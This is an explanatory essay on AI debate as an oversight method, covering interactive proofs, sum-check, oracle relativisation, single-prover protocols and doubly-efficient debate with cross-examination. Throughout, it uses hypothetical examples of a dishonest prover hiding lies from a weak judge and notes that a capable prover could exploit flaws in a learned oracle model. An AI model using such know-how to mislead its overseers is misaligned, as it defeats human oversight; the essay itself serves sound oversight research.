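# What the interactive-proof guarantees for AI debate require to be stated in advance

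## How a weak judge can check a strong prover

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human overseers cannot answer alone. Two strong systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, intended to be a person, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers would train the systems to win these debates, hoping that the surest way to win is to give a true answer and defend it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

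Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, illustrate the need for such checks with a model that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be correct, meaning that a careful human reader would approve it. But no developer can pay experts to read a whole contract for each training example. Irving and colleagues distinguish levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others but can recognize a good performance, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. Harder still are answers with flaws too subtle for the judge to notice. A second system could point out these flaws, but its objections may also have flaws that someone has to point out. A debate continues through these objections until it reaches something the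 judge can settle.

### Problems, provers and verifiers

Complexity theorists work mostly with yes-or-no problems, and they represent each one as a *language*, the set of all inputs for which the correct answer is "yes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of recognising primes, where the language is the set of prime numbers. An algorithm solves the problem if it can tell, for any number, whether the number belongs to the set. The running example here is a related problem: given two numbers N and k, are there exactly k primes below N? The language is the set of pairs (N, k) for which the answer is yes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), so the language contains (16, 6) but not (16, 7). Each of the infinitely many pairs is either in the language or not before anyone asks about it.

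Three classes of problem come up throughout the theory of debate. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length. A number's length is how many digits it has. For a number with 100 binary digits, a method whose step count is the square of the length takes 10,000 steps, while trying every smaller number as a divisor takes about 10³⁰. Testing whether a number is prime is in P, because Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time test in 2004.

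NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, if the problem is whether a large number has a divisor smaller than a trillion, such a divisor is a witness. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding divisors, but a single division can confirm one.

PSPACE is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve using an amount of memory no greater than a fixed power of the input's length, however long the algorithm runs. Since an algorithm can reuse its memory, it may run for exponentially many steps. For example, an algorithm can count the primes below N by testing each number in turn and keeping a running total. It needs memory only for the current number, the total and some scratch work, but if N has 100 binary digits, it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

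Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that each larger class contains problems that the smaller ones don't, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has proved this, even for P and PSPACE. The claim that debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide problems it couldn't solve alone therefore depends on a conjecture, though one that hardly anyone expects to be false.

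In an *interactive proof*, an idea from the mid-1980s, a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that an input belongs to a language. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the prover as powerful but untrusted and the verifier as weak; in AI safety, the prover is an AI model and the verifier is a human. Debate adds a second prover, who argues that the input does not belong to the language. In this literature, provers are also called "debaters" and the verifier is also called the "judge".

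A protocol, the set of rules the parties follow, must come with two guarantees, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define for debate. In their definition, Alice is the prover who argues for "yes" and Bob is her opponent. *Completeness* means that if the input belongs to the language and Alice plays honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that if the input does not belong to the language and Bob plays honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever Alice does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make errors as rare as one likes. If nothing in the protocol is random, c is 1 and s is 0, and the honest side always wins.

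The soundness condition for debate assumes that a liar faces an honest and competent opponent. With a single prover, there is no opponent, so the verifier's own checks have to stop every liar. The debate condition therefore guarantees nothing when Alice lies and Bob fails to expose the lie.

### The debate game

In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues propose, two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides who won. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debate.

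The example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing the merits of beaches or comparing average temperatures. A debater who drops that line, as Alice would if she suddenly suggested Hawaii, concedes the point and should lose.

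The full reason for an answer is a tree of every argument, every reply, every reply to that reply and so on, which is far too large for anyone to read. A debate traces one path through the tree. The path is evidence about the whole tree because at each fork a debater picked the branch that looked strongest for their side. The board game Go works the same way. An amateur cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two equally strong professionals, which is some evidence about the opening.

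### Each round adds a quantifier

Irving and colleagues formalize the game by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time and outputs one bit, "true" or "false". They give the debaters unlimited computing power. The question is then how hard a problem H can solve by judging their debate.

With no debaters, H answers the question q directly, which it can do for the problems in P. Suppose Alice can make one statement x before H decides. The correct answer is then "yes" exactly when there exists an x that makes H output "true", written ∃x H(q, x). Such an x is called a witness, and the problems H can settle this way are those in NP. If Bob can then reply with a statement y, chosen to make H output "false", Alice wins when there exists an x such that H outputs "true" for all y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). A third statement adds another "there exists", and a fourth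 adds another "for all". Each fixed number of rounds corresponds to a level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, the problems H can settle are those in PSPACE.

In *Games, Generalized Geography*, a lecture for MIT students, Sipser explains why a logical formula can describe who wins a game. He uses a game in which two players, Exist and For All, fill in a formula's variables from left to right. Exist picks the values of the variables that follow a "there exists" and tries to make the formula true, while For All picks the others and tries to make it false. In the formula "there exists x such that for all y, x or y is true", Exist wins by setting x to true, whatever For All does. If the ending is changed to "x equals y", For All wins by choosing the opposite of x. Exist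 can force a win exactly when the formula is true, because both statements mean that there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on to the end.

Irving and colleagues prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge H so that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps solves the problem. Their two-line proof cites a result from Sipser's textbook that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of alternating quantifiers ending in a polynomial-time H.

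A protocol that Irving and colleagues give for simulations shows the idea behind the textbook result. Suppose a computation needs little memory but runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and Alice claims that it ends in "yes". Because the memory is small, she can briefly state what it contains at the halfway point. If her claim about the outcome is false, at least one half of the computation does not run as she describes, and Bob names one that does not. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which H can carry out itself. Alice's midpoints correspond to "there exists" in the formula, and Bob's choices correspond to "for all".

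Debate cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm with modest memory could play through every possible debate in turn and work out who wins. Chen and colleagues therefore restate the theorem as DEBATE = PSPACE. A 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single prover can also convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, but under stricter conditions.

The theorem starts with a problem, expressed as a language. Someone then chooses the judge H and the number of rounds to suit that problem, and the debaters receive a question only after that. A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), makes this explicit in its definitions, where both provers and the verifier know the function under dispute and the length of the debate is the same for every input.

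### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the exact number of primes up to some very large limit, but small numbers show the mechanism just as well. For example, Alice might claim that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6.

Alice must back up any total by splitting the range in half and giving a count for each half. The judge checks that the counts add up to her total. Bob then points to the half where he thinks the count is wrong, and Alice must split that half the same way. She can place her surplus prime wherever she likes. Suppose she hides it among the larger numbers each time.

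| Disputed range | Alice's total | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four rounds, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests that one number, finds that it is 3 times 5, and gives Bob the win.

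Once Alice had given a false total, she could not avoid losing. If a total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must also be wrong, so every split leaves an error for Bob to pursue. If she had put the surplus in the lower half at the start, with counts of 5 and 2, Bob would have chosen that half instead, and she would have ended up defending 0, 1, 4 or 6 as a prime. If her counts had not added up, she would have lost immediately. Her best strategy is to open with the true figure of 6, because she can then give true counts all the way down, and Bob ends up disputing a correct statement about a single number whichever halves he picks.

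For a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge does only 100 additions and one primality test, without counting any primes.

Bob, however, has to know which half is wrong. Suppose he picks the numbers from 0 to 7 in the first round, where Alice's count of 4 is correct. She can then be truthful for the rest of the debate, finish with the claim that 7 is prime, and win with a false total. If she makes exactly one half wrong at each split and Bob guesses, he has a 1 in 16 chance of catching her. With a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰. To do better than guess, Bob needs the true counts. At that size, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for computing them takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, or roughly a million billion. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always compute the counts. More generally, Beth Barnes,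 who ran early experiments with human debaters, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the opponent was raising all the relevant criticisms.

The judge can read even less. In a protocol from the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, the provers dispute the output of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the name of the gate, one for its value and two for its inputs. Here too, the check works only if Bob finds the bad gate.

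### How much Irving and colleagues claim

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to master all of PSPACE. The theorem leads them to hope that what a debate can establish will be limited by how capable the debaters are and how well developers can train them, rather than by the judge's weakness. They also note that the theorem assumes a limited judge that never makes a mistake and debaters that can compute anything.

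The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on its central claim, that debaters will find it "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical question whose answer may differ from one setting to another. The theorem cannot settle it, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, for whom refuting a lie is never hard. Real debaters have limits, so if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Training two copies of one model against each other keeps them evenly matched, but it doesn't help when an argument has a flaw that neither copy can feasibly find.

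Chen and colleagues, who want to do without the second prover, object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They find the last requirement especially worrying. The theorem doesn't assume truthfulness separately, because under optimal play the debater with the true side wins by telling the truth. But the criticism is fair for debate between real models, because nobody has proved that training two models against each other reaches optimal play or stays there.

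The 2018 paper offers only a little experimental support. The judge is an image classifier that sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels are random, it names the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two programs see the whole image and take turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. If the dishonest program must name its digit at the start, the honest program wins on 88.9% of the images. If the dishonest program doesn't have to commit and wins whenever the judge picks any wrong digit, the figure drops to 74.4%. With four pixels the gap is wider, 85.2% against 59.7%. Irving and colleagues explain that committing in advance reduces the number of arguments the debate has to cover. Alice's counts of primes have the same effect, since she has to state them before Bob chooses a half. The experiment is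 very different from a debate in words, because every image has a known correct label and the programs cannot reveal false pixels.

Irving and colleagues ultimately have in mind debates in natural language before a human judge. In one of their examples, the debaters argue the question "Should we interview Eve?" from her résumé and links to her past work. A person replaces the algorithm H and judges by an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Irving and colleagues concede that the complexity result may not carry over when the debaters need powerful but informal reasoning, or when people cannot formalise the standards by which they judge.

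The pair (16, 7) was outside its language before Alice said anything, and anyone can repeat the judge's final test on the number 15. In the debate about Eve, nobody has written down the set of applicants who should be interviewed, or an algorithm that recognises a good reason for interviewing one. Does a guarantee that holds for counting primes give the judge any assurance in that debate?

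## Why a single prover needs the claim as a formula and two provers do not

The lack of a written standard for the question about Eve matters more in some protocols than in others. Interactive proofs with a single prover have the strictest requirement. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a weak verifier can decide the same problems with one prover as it can with two debaters, but it must have the claim as a logical formula and do arithmetic on it. A debate judge needs only the answer to one yes-or-no question at the end, which a person can supply without a formula.

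### Checking a count with no opponent

In *sum-check*, the protocol behind IP = PSPACE, a prover convinces a verifier of how many combinations of true and false values for a formula's variables make the formula true. For example, Alice, the prover, might claim that 3 of the 4 combinations make "x or y" true. The verifier could try all four, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so the protocol has to let the verifier check the claim without trying them all.

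The verifier first turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which equals 0 when both variables are 0 and 1 for the other three combinations. Alice's claim is now that these four values add up to 3. All the arithmetic is modulo 7, so only the remainder after division by 7 counts. For example, 11 is the same as 4, and −7 is the same as 0. The translation is useful because the polynomial x + y − xy also has a value when x is 5, which is neither true nor false, and the verifier uses such extra points to catch lies.

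Alice first adds up the polynomial over both values of y, leaving x open. With y = 0 the polynomial is x, and with y = 1 it is 1, so she sends x + 1. The verifier checks that the values of x + 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3. It then picks a random number from 0 to 6, say x = 5, where x + 1 is 6. Alice now has to show that the original polynomial, with x fixed at 5, adds up to 6 over the two values of y. She sends 5 − 4y, which is x + y − xy with 5 in place of x. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6. The verifier picks y = 3, where 5 − 4y is −7, or 0 modulo 7. No variables remain, so the verifier computes the original polynomial itself as 5 + 3 − 15, also gets 0, and accepts.

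Suppose Alice claims 4 instead. She has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1, with values 1 and 3. At x = 5 this gives 11, which is 4 modulo 7, but the true sum there is 6, so she now has to defend another false claim. She sends 5 + y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 6, which again add up to 11, or 4. At y = 3 it gives 8, or 1. The verifier computes the value from the formula, gets 0 instead of 1, and rejects.

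Alice goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick a point where her false polynomial agrees with the true one. Neither variable appears squared, so the verifier accepts only straight lines from her, and two different straight lines cross at most once. Her chance of going undetected is therefore at most 1 in 7 for each pick and at most 27% over the two rounds. With a prime near a billion in place of 7, the two-round limit is about two in a billion.

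With a single prover, nobody tells the verifier where the error is, as Bob did in the prime-counting debate when he said which half of the range held it. Alice's 2x + 1 is correct for x = 0 and wrong for x = 1, so a verifier who chose only between those two points would miss the lie half the time. With 100 variables, Alice could hide the error from such a verifier in almost every run. But her polynomial is right at only one of the seven points from 0 to 6, so a verifier who picks randomly among them hits the error six times out of seven.

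For a formula with 100 variables, the protocol takes 100 rounds and ends with one evaluation of the polynomial. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) credits Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan with proving that a single prover can handle the whole polynomial hierarchy, and Shamir with extending the result to PSPACE. The extension also turns quantifiers into arithmetic. "For all y" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1, "there exists y" combines the two values using the arithmetic version of "or", and extra steps keep the polynomials from growing too large.

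### A question with no answer

The last step needs the formula because the verifier had to know that the condition was "x or y" to find the value at (5, 3). Suppose the condition is instead a lawyer's judgement of whether a contract is acceptable, where x stands for whether it includes a penalty clause and y for whether it includes an exemption. The lawyer can judge the contract with both clauses, with either one or with neither. But x = 5 and y = 3 do not describe a contract, so the verifier cannot ask the lawyer for the value there.

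The lawyer's four answers do determine the value at (5, 3). Write a for the answer about the contract with neither clause, b for the one with only the penalty, c for the one with only the exemption and d for the one with both. The value is 8a − 10b − 12c + 15d, which equals a + 4b + 2c + d modulo 7. For "x or y", where a is 0 and the others are 1, the second sum is 7, which is 0 modulo 7, as before. But the sum depends on every answer, so a verifier without the formula must collect all of them. If contracts can vary in 100 such ways, the verifier must ask about 2¹⁰⁰ contracts. The verifier also can't rely on Alice for the value, since the last step exists to check her.

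### Theorems that fail with an oracle

Complexity theorists call a source like the lawyer an *oracle*. Anyone can ask it a question and get an answer in one step, but nobody can see how it reaches that answer. A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when every party can query the same oracle, whichever oracle it is. A superscript marks the oracle, so IP^O contains the problems that a single prover can prove to a verifier when both can query O.

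Many statements in complexity theory are true with some oracles and false with others. Since 1975, theorists have known of one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. In 1988, Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle with which a single prover is not enough even for co-NP, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a witness. An example is the claim that an oracle answers "no" to every question 100 bits long. A single "yes" would refute it, but any of the 2¹⁰⁰ questions could have that answer, and Alice, who wants the verifier to accept, will not point it out. According to Chang and colleagues, oracles of this kind led researchers to believe for a while that IP did not contain co-NP even without an oracle. Sum-check showed that it does. The protocol works because it uses the formula, which an oracle does not reveal.

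Fortnow and Sipser's oracle was specially constructed, but Chang and colleagues proved a similar result for typical oracles. If a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers, the probability that IP^O equals PSPACE^O is zero. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the questions of length n. An algorithm with little memory can solve it by asking all 2ⁿ questions in turn and using one bit to track whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd or even.

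Suppose Alice can convince some verifier when the number is odd. The verifier has time for only polynomially many questions, so there must be some question q that it hardly ever asks. If only the oracle's answer to q changes, the number of "yes" answers becomes even and Alice's claim becomes false. But she can follow the same strategy, and the verifier will see no difference unless it asks q. If it accepted the true claim with probability above 2/3 and asks q less than a third of the time, it accepts the false claim with probability above 1/3, which is more than the definition of IP allows. For example, a verifier that asks a million questions of length 100 has, on average, roughly a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of asking any particular one. Chang and colleagues show that, at every sufficiently large length, the verifier fails for more than a third of all oracles. The chance that it is right at every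 length is therefore zero.

The result extends to proofs with several cooperating provers, whom the verifier questions separately. Adding a second prover on Alice's side doesn't help, because neither has a reason to mention q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that the PCP theorem also fails with a black box. Without a black box, the theorem lets a verifier check a suitably encoded solution by reading only three random bits of it.

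Both oracle arguments rely on exponentially many possible questions. Developers would settle for less, such as checking a computation that consults people 10,000 times with a verifier that consults them far less often. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can do this for all computations. Chen and colleagues explain that the difficulty comes from computations that make many calls to a random oracle and whose output depends on every answer being right. For example, a contract with 10,000 passages might be correct only if a careful reader would approve each one. If Alice vouches for all of them and one is bad, a verifier that has a person read 100 passages at random finds it 1% of the time. To be sure of finding it, the person has to read the whole contract.

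### What an opponent adds

In a debate over the same contract, Bob names the bad passage and the judge reads that one.

Two provers can just as easily settle the problem that defeats single provers in the proof by Chang and colleagues. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the 100-bit questions. As in the debate about primes, she has to keep splitting the questions in half, but now she says whether the number of "yes" answers in each half is odd or even. Each time, Bob picks the half where she is wrong. After 100 rounds, she is committed to the oracle's answer to a single question, which the judge checks by asking the oracle.

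Changing the answer to q made no difference to the single-prover verifier, because the only other party, the prover, knew about q and wanted to keep it hidden. In a debate, Bob wants the judge to find q. If the answer to q changes, he makes different choices that lead the judge to it.

In the general proof that debate reaches PSPACE, the debaters likewise end up disagreeing about one step of a computation. The judge carries out that step, whether it is ordinary arithmetic or a call to the oracle. The proof does not depend on how the oracle works, so the theorem holds with every oracle. As with the primes, Bob needs the theorem's unlimited computing power to find the error, because here he has to know the parity of up to 2⁹⁹ answers. For provers with limited computing power, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a version that covers computations of realistic length.

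### Must a result relativise to matter for AI safety?

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has turned this contrast into a requirement. Chen and colleagues quote the team as saying that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The team's reasoning is that the verifier is a person. Developers can put questions to a person, but they don't have that person's judgement as a circuit or a formula, and they cannot evaluate it at x = 5. In a proof about AI oversight, the person therefore acts as an oracle, so the proof cannot use theorems that depend on the oracle's inner workings.

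This is a sensible rule of thumb for tasks that only people can judge. It doesn't apply where a program can check the answer, because sum-check can then use the verifier's code. Chen and colleagues cite work by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum on "self-proving" models, which learn to prove to a verifier that their answers are correct, using an ordinary interactive proof. The self-proving method suits computations that already have such proofs.

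A protocol that relativises may still fail with real models, because the debaters may miss an error even when a person would recognise it at once. The oracle represents what people cannot explain about their own judgement, not the limits of the debaters.

A more basic objection is that human judgement is not a random oracle. The counterexamples only rule out methods that work for every oracle and every computation, so a single prover might still be able to convince a verifier about the computations developers care about, with people answering the questions. The impossibility proofs don't apply if human answers have some exploitable structure, or if the results that matter don't depend on every answer.

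### Single-prover protocols for two special cases

Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two evenly matched models, one of them truthful, so they look for conditions under which a single prover is enough even with an oracle. They find one condition on the computation and one on the oracle.

The computation must be *robust*. It is ε-robust if, on every input, changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers leaves the result the same. If ε is 1% and the computation makes 10,000 oracle queries, any 100 answers can be wrong without changing the result.

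The simplest of their protocols for this case uses cryptography. Alice runs the whole computation and records every question she asks the oracle, with its answer. She sends the verifier a hash of this list, a short fingerprint that commits her to it. She can later reveal any entry and show that it was on the list, but she cannot feasibly alter one. She then proves that the computation, if run with the answers on the list, ends in "yes". Because those answers are now ordinary data, this claim no longer involves the oracle, and she can prove it with a single-prover method that Kilian published in 1992. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random, has Alice reveal them, and asks the oracle the same questions to check her answers.

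If more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong, the verifier's random sample misses them all with a probability of at most 1/e², or about 14%. If fewer are wrong, the sample may well miss them, but robustness guarantees that the claimed result is correct anyway. With ε at 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 10 million. Repeating the protocol makes errors rarer.

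The second condition restricts the oracle and allows the computation to be arbitrarily fragile. The oracle must be a polynomial of low degree, and it must return its value at any number in the arithmetic, including numbers that do not stand for a question. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all her questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, obtains the values of both polynomials there, and queries the oracle once to check whether they match. As with 2x + 1 above, a polynomial with any error is wrong at almost every point, so this check nearly always exposes a false list.

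Chen and colleagues give four protocols. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The error rate is at most 1 in 2^σ, and d is the number of levels when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

| What the protocol assumes | Which provers it is secure against | Questions the verifier asks the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, no question depends on an earlier answer | All, however powerful | σ/ε |
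| Robust computation, questions depend on earlier answers | All, however powerful | σd/ε |
| Robust computation, questions may depend on earlier answers | Those limited to polynomial time | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle, any computation | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 |

Security against all provers requires more verifier time as well as extra questions. In the first two protocols, which provide it, the verifier's running time includes a term that grows with the total number of oracle calls in the computation, even though the number of calls the verifier makes does not. The other two protocols are secure only if the prover's computing power is limited, because a prover that could break the cryptography could change the list after committing to it.

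In all four protocols, Alice and the verifier start with the same description of a circuit, which specifies how the computation produces each question and combines the answers. Alice's proof that the listed answers lead to "yes" refers to this circuit, and without it there would be nothing to prove. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier knows what the computation is, although it is too weak to carry it out. They leave open the case where the verifier has no description of the computation, as when people want an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves.

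### Whether human judgement meets the conditions

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. They argue that because people make mistakes, a result that a few mistaken answers could overturn would not mean much. For fragile tasks, they suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy protects against people's random slips, which would be scattered over the whole contract. It does not make a fragile task robust in the sense that the theorem requires, because Alice can put all her false answers where they do the most damage. Suppose that 101 people judge each of the contract's 10,000 passages and the majority decides. Alice can then make a bad contract look good with 51 false answers about the same passage, out of 1,010,000 answers in total. The computation therefore tolerates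 at most 50 wrong answers, or about 1 in 20,000, and a verifier that checks 2/ε entries would have to ask about 40,000 questions. One person reading the entire contract would have to answer only 10,000. Adding more people per passage would not help, because the number of false answers Alice needs grows in proportion to the total.

Tasks that depend on an overall impression tolerate wrong answers better. For example, the question might be whether readers find at least 90% of a manual's pages clear. If they find 99% clear, many answers can be wrong without changing the verdict, but if they find exactly 90% clear, one wrong answer can change it. The definition requires the result to be stable for every input, so the computation is robust only if borderline manuals never come up. Someone also has to know ε before the protocol begins, because it determines how many entries the verifier checks.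 Chen and colleagues do not claim to know how common robust tasks are, and they leave it to future work to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

The condition on the oracle is harder for people to meet. Chen and colleagues note that a standard construction turns any database of yes-or-no entries into a low-degree oracle, and they suggest the web as an example. A computer can calculate such an oracle's value at a new point by going through all the entries. In principle, the same construction applies to a lawyer's answers about contracts, but as the value at (5, 3) showed, it needs the answer to every possible question. The verifier's single question to the oracle takes little work only if something else can go through all those answers.

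Developers could train a model to predict the lawyer's answers and use it as the oracle. The model is itself a kind of formula, so methods that need one would apply. Chen and colleagues see their low-degree protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple model can learn. But such a proof would establish only what the model predicts the lawyer would say, so any systematic error in the model would carry over into the verdict without violating the theorem. A capable prover would have a strong incentive to look for cases where the model is wrong.

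So for fragile tasks that only people can judge, no known single-prover method can replace an opponent. For robust tasks, a single prover may be enough if someone can write down the circuit. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) identify the circuit as a main difference from their own debate protocol, which also needs arguments that survive small errors. Chen and colleagues fix the entire computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues fix only the rule for settling a larger claim from the answers to smaller ones, and Alice chooses the smaller claims during the debate.

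## Human judgement as an oracle

People can often write down how they would decide whether a contract is sound or an applicant is good, even though nobody can write a formula for either. Doubly-efficient debate, a family of protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on this. Developers write a procedure M in ordinary language. When a step requires judgement, M sends a yes-or-no question to an oracle O, which stands for people. M^O(x) denotes the result of running M on an input x with O answering the questions. Alice claims that M^O(x) = 1, meaning the procedure ends in "yes", and Bob disputes it.

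### A plan in ordinary language

The paper's example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Keep only randomized trials that have no clear methodological flaws and that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
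3. Pool the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study.
4. Use meta-regression to look for the sources of those differences.

The plan is M, and the existing literature is x. Suppose that M outputs 1 if the pooled estimate shows an improvement and 0 otherwise. A computer can do the statistics, but whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, so M has to query the oracle O. The oracle can also include other sources that the debaters can query but not look inside, such as search engines and sensors.

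The language here is the set of inputs for which M^O(x) = 1, so a verdict is correct if it matches what M would return if O answered all of M's queries. The theorems guarantee only this agreement, not that M was a good way to answer the researcher's question. For example, if caffeine helps students only on the night before an exam, a plan restricted to six-week trials may well return "no", and a debate that returns "no" would then be correct.

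In this model, people are the oracle. The verifier is a short algorithm that looks up part of the debate and decides what to ask them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with its own model, in which a person is the verifier and may carry out a check incorrectly.

### Settling a debate with one step

In the simplest version, O always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out the complete run of M, called the transcript, including every study she found, her verdict on each, and every line of arithmetic. Bob then names one step he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads only that step and those entries, then repeats the step if it is a calculation or asks O if it is a judgement. Alice wins if the step is right and loses otherwise.

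Suppose Alice finds 400 studies, and an honest review of them would answer "no". To get a "yes", she excludes study 212, a sound trial that found no benefit, and records that it has a clear flaw. Her later arithmetic is correct for the studies she kept. Bob names the exclusion, a person reads study 212 and finds no clear flaw, and Alice loses. If Bob had named the pooled estimate instead, he would have lost, because the estimate follows from Alice's list even though it is too high. The verifier judges each step only against the entries that the step relies on.

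One check is enough because if every step follows from the entries before it, the last entry must be M^O(x), so a transcript with a false ending contains at least one bad step. Bob can find one by running M himself and looking for the first place where his transcript differs from Alice's. If Alice is honest, Bob has no bad step to name. The honest side always wins, so completeness is 1 and soundness is 0.

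If M takes T steps and each question to O is l bits long, the honest debater needs time O(T log T) and the verifier needs O(l log T), where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". The logarithms come from keeping track of positions in the transcript. For example, Bob can name any step of a 10,000-step run in 14 bits. The verifier asks O at most one question, however long the run is.

An honest Bob could need around 2⁵⁰ steps in the debate about primes, but here he needs little more time than it takes to run M once, even if Alice spent far longer devising her lie. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the paper from the same research group, concludes that debates can be designed so that lying is harder than refuting a lie, provided the computation splits into steps that people can judge. Irving and colleagues had left that claim for experiments to test.

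The debaters also need O's answers to run M. During training, they predict what a person would say, using what they learned in pretraining and in earlier debates. Only the verifier's question goes to a real person, so each debate requires one human judgement. After training, the developers keep running the debates but stop asking people. They accept Alice's answer unless Bob points to a flaw.

### Questioning copies that cannot confer

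The protocol relies on *cross-examination*, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. In cross-examination, either debater or the verifier can question independent copies of Alice and Bob that cannot communicate with one another. The verifier can also read only selected parts of the transcript. With language models, developers can run several copies of the same model or, with less compute, delete the earlier messages from the model's context before asking the question.

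Copies are useful because a liar who knows what the judge has already asked can change later answers to hide the lie. Suppose Alice reports that 38 of the 400 studies passed, when only 37 did. If Bob goes through the list with her, she can wait to see which studies he checks carefully and then claim that the extra one is somewhere else. A copy that doesn't know what Bob has asked the others can't adjust its answers this way, so the copies all have to claim that the same study passed.

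According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cross-examination extends the reach of debate between unlimited debaters from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long witnesses. With limited debaters, cross-examination saves the verifier work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination, in which the debaters keep halving the run of M until they reach one step. That protocol also needs only a constant number of questions to O, but the verifier has to check a full copy of M's memory in every round. In a meta-analysis, that memory would include all the data extracted so far.

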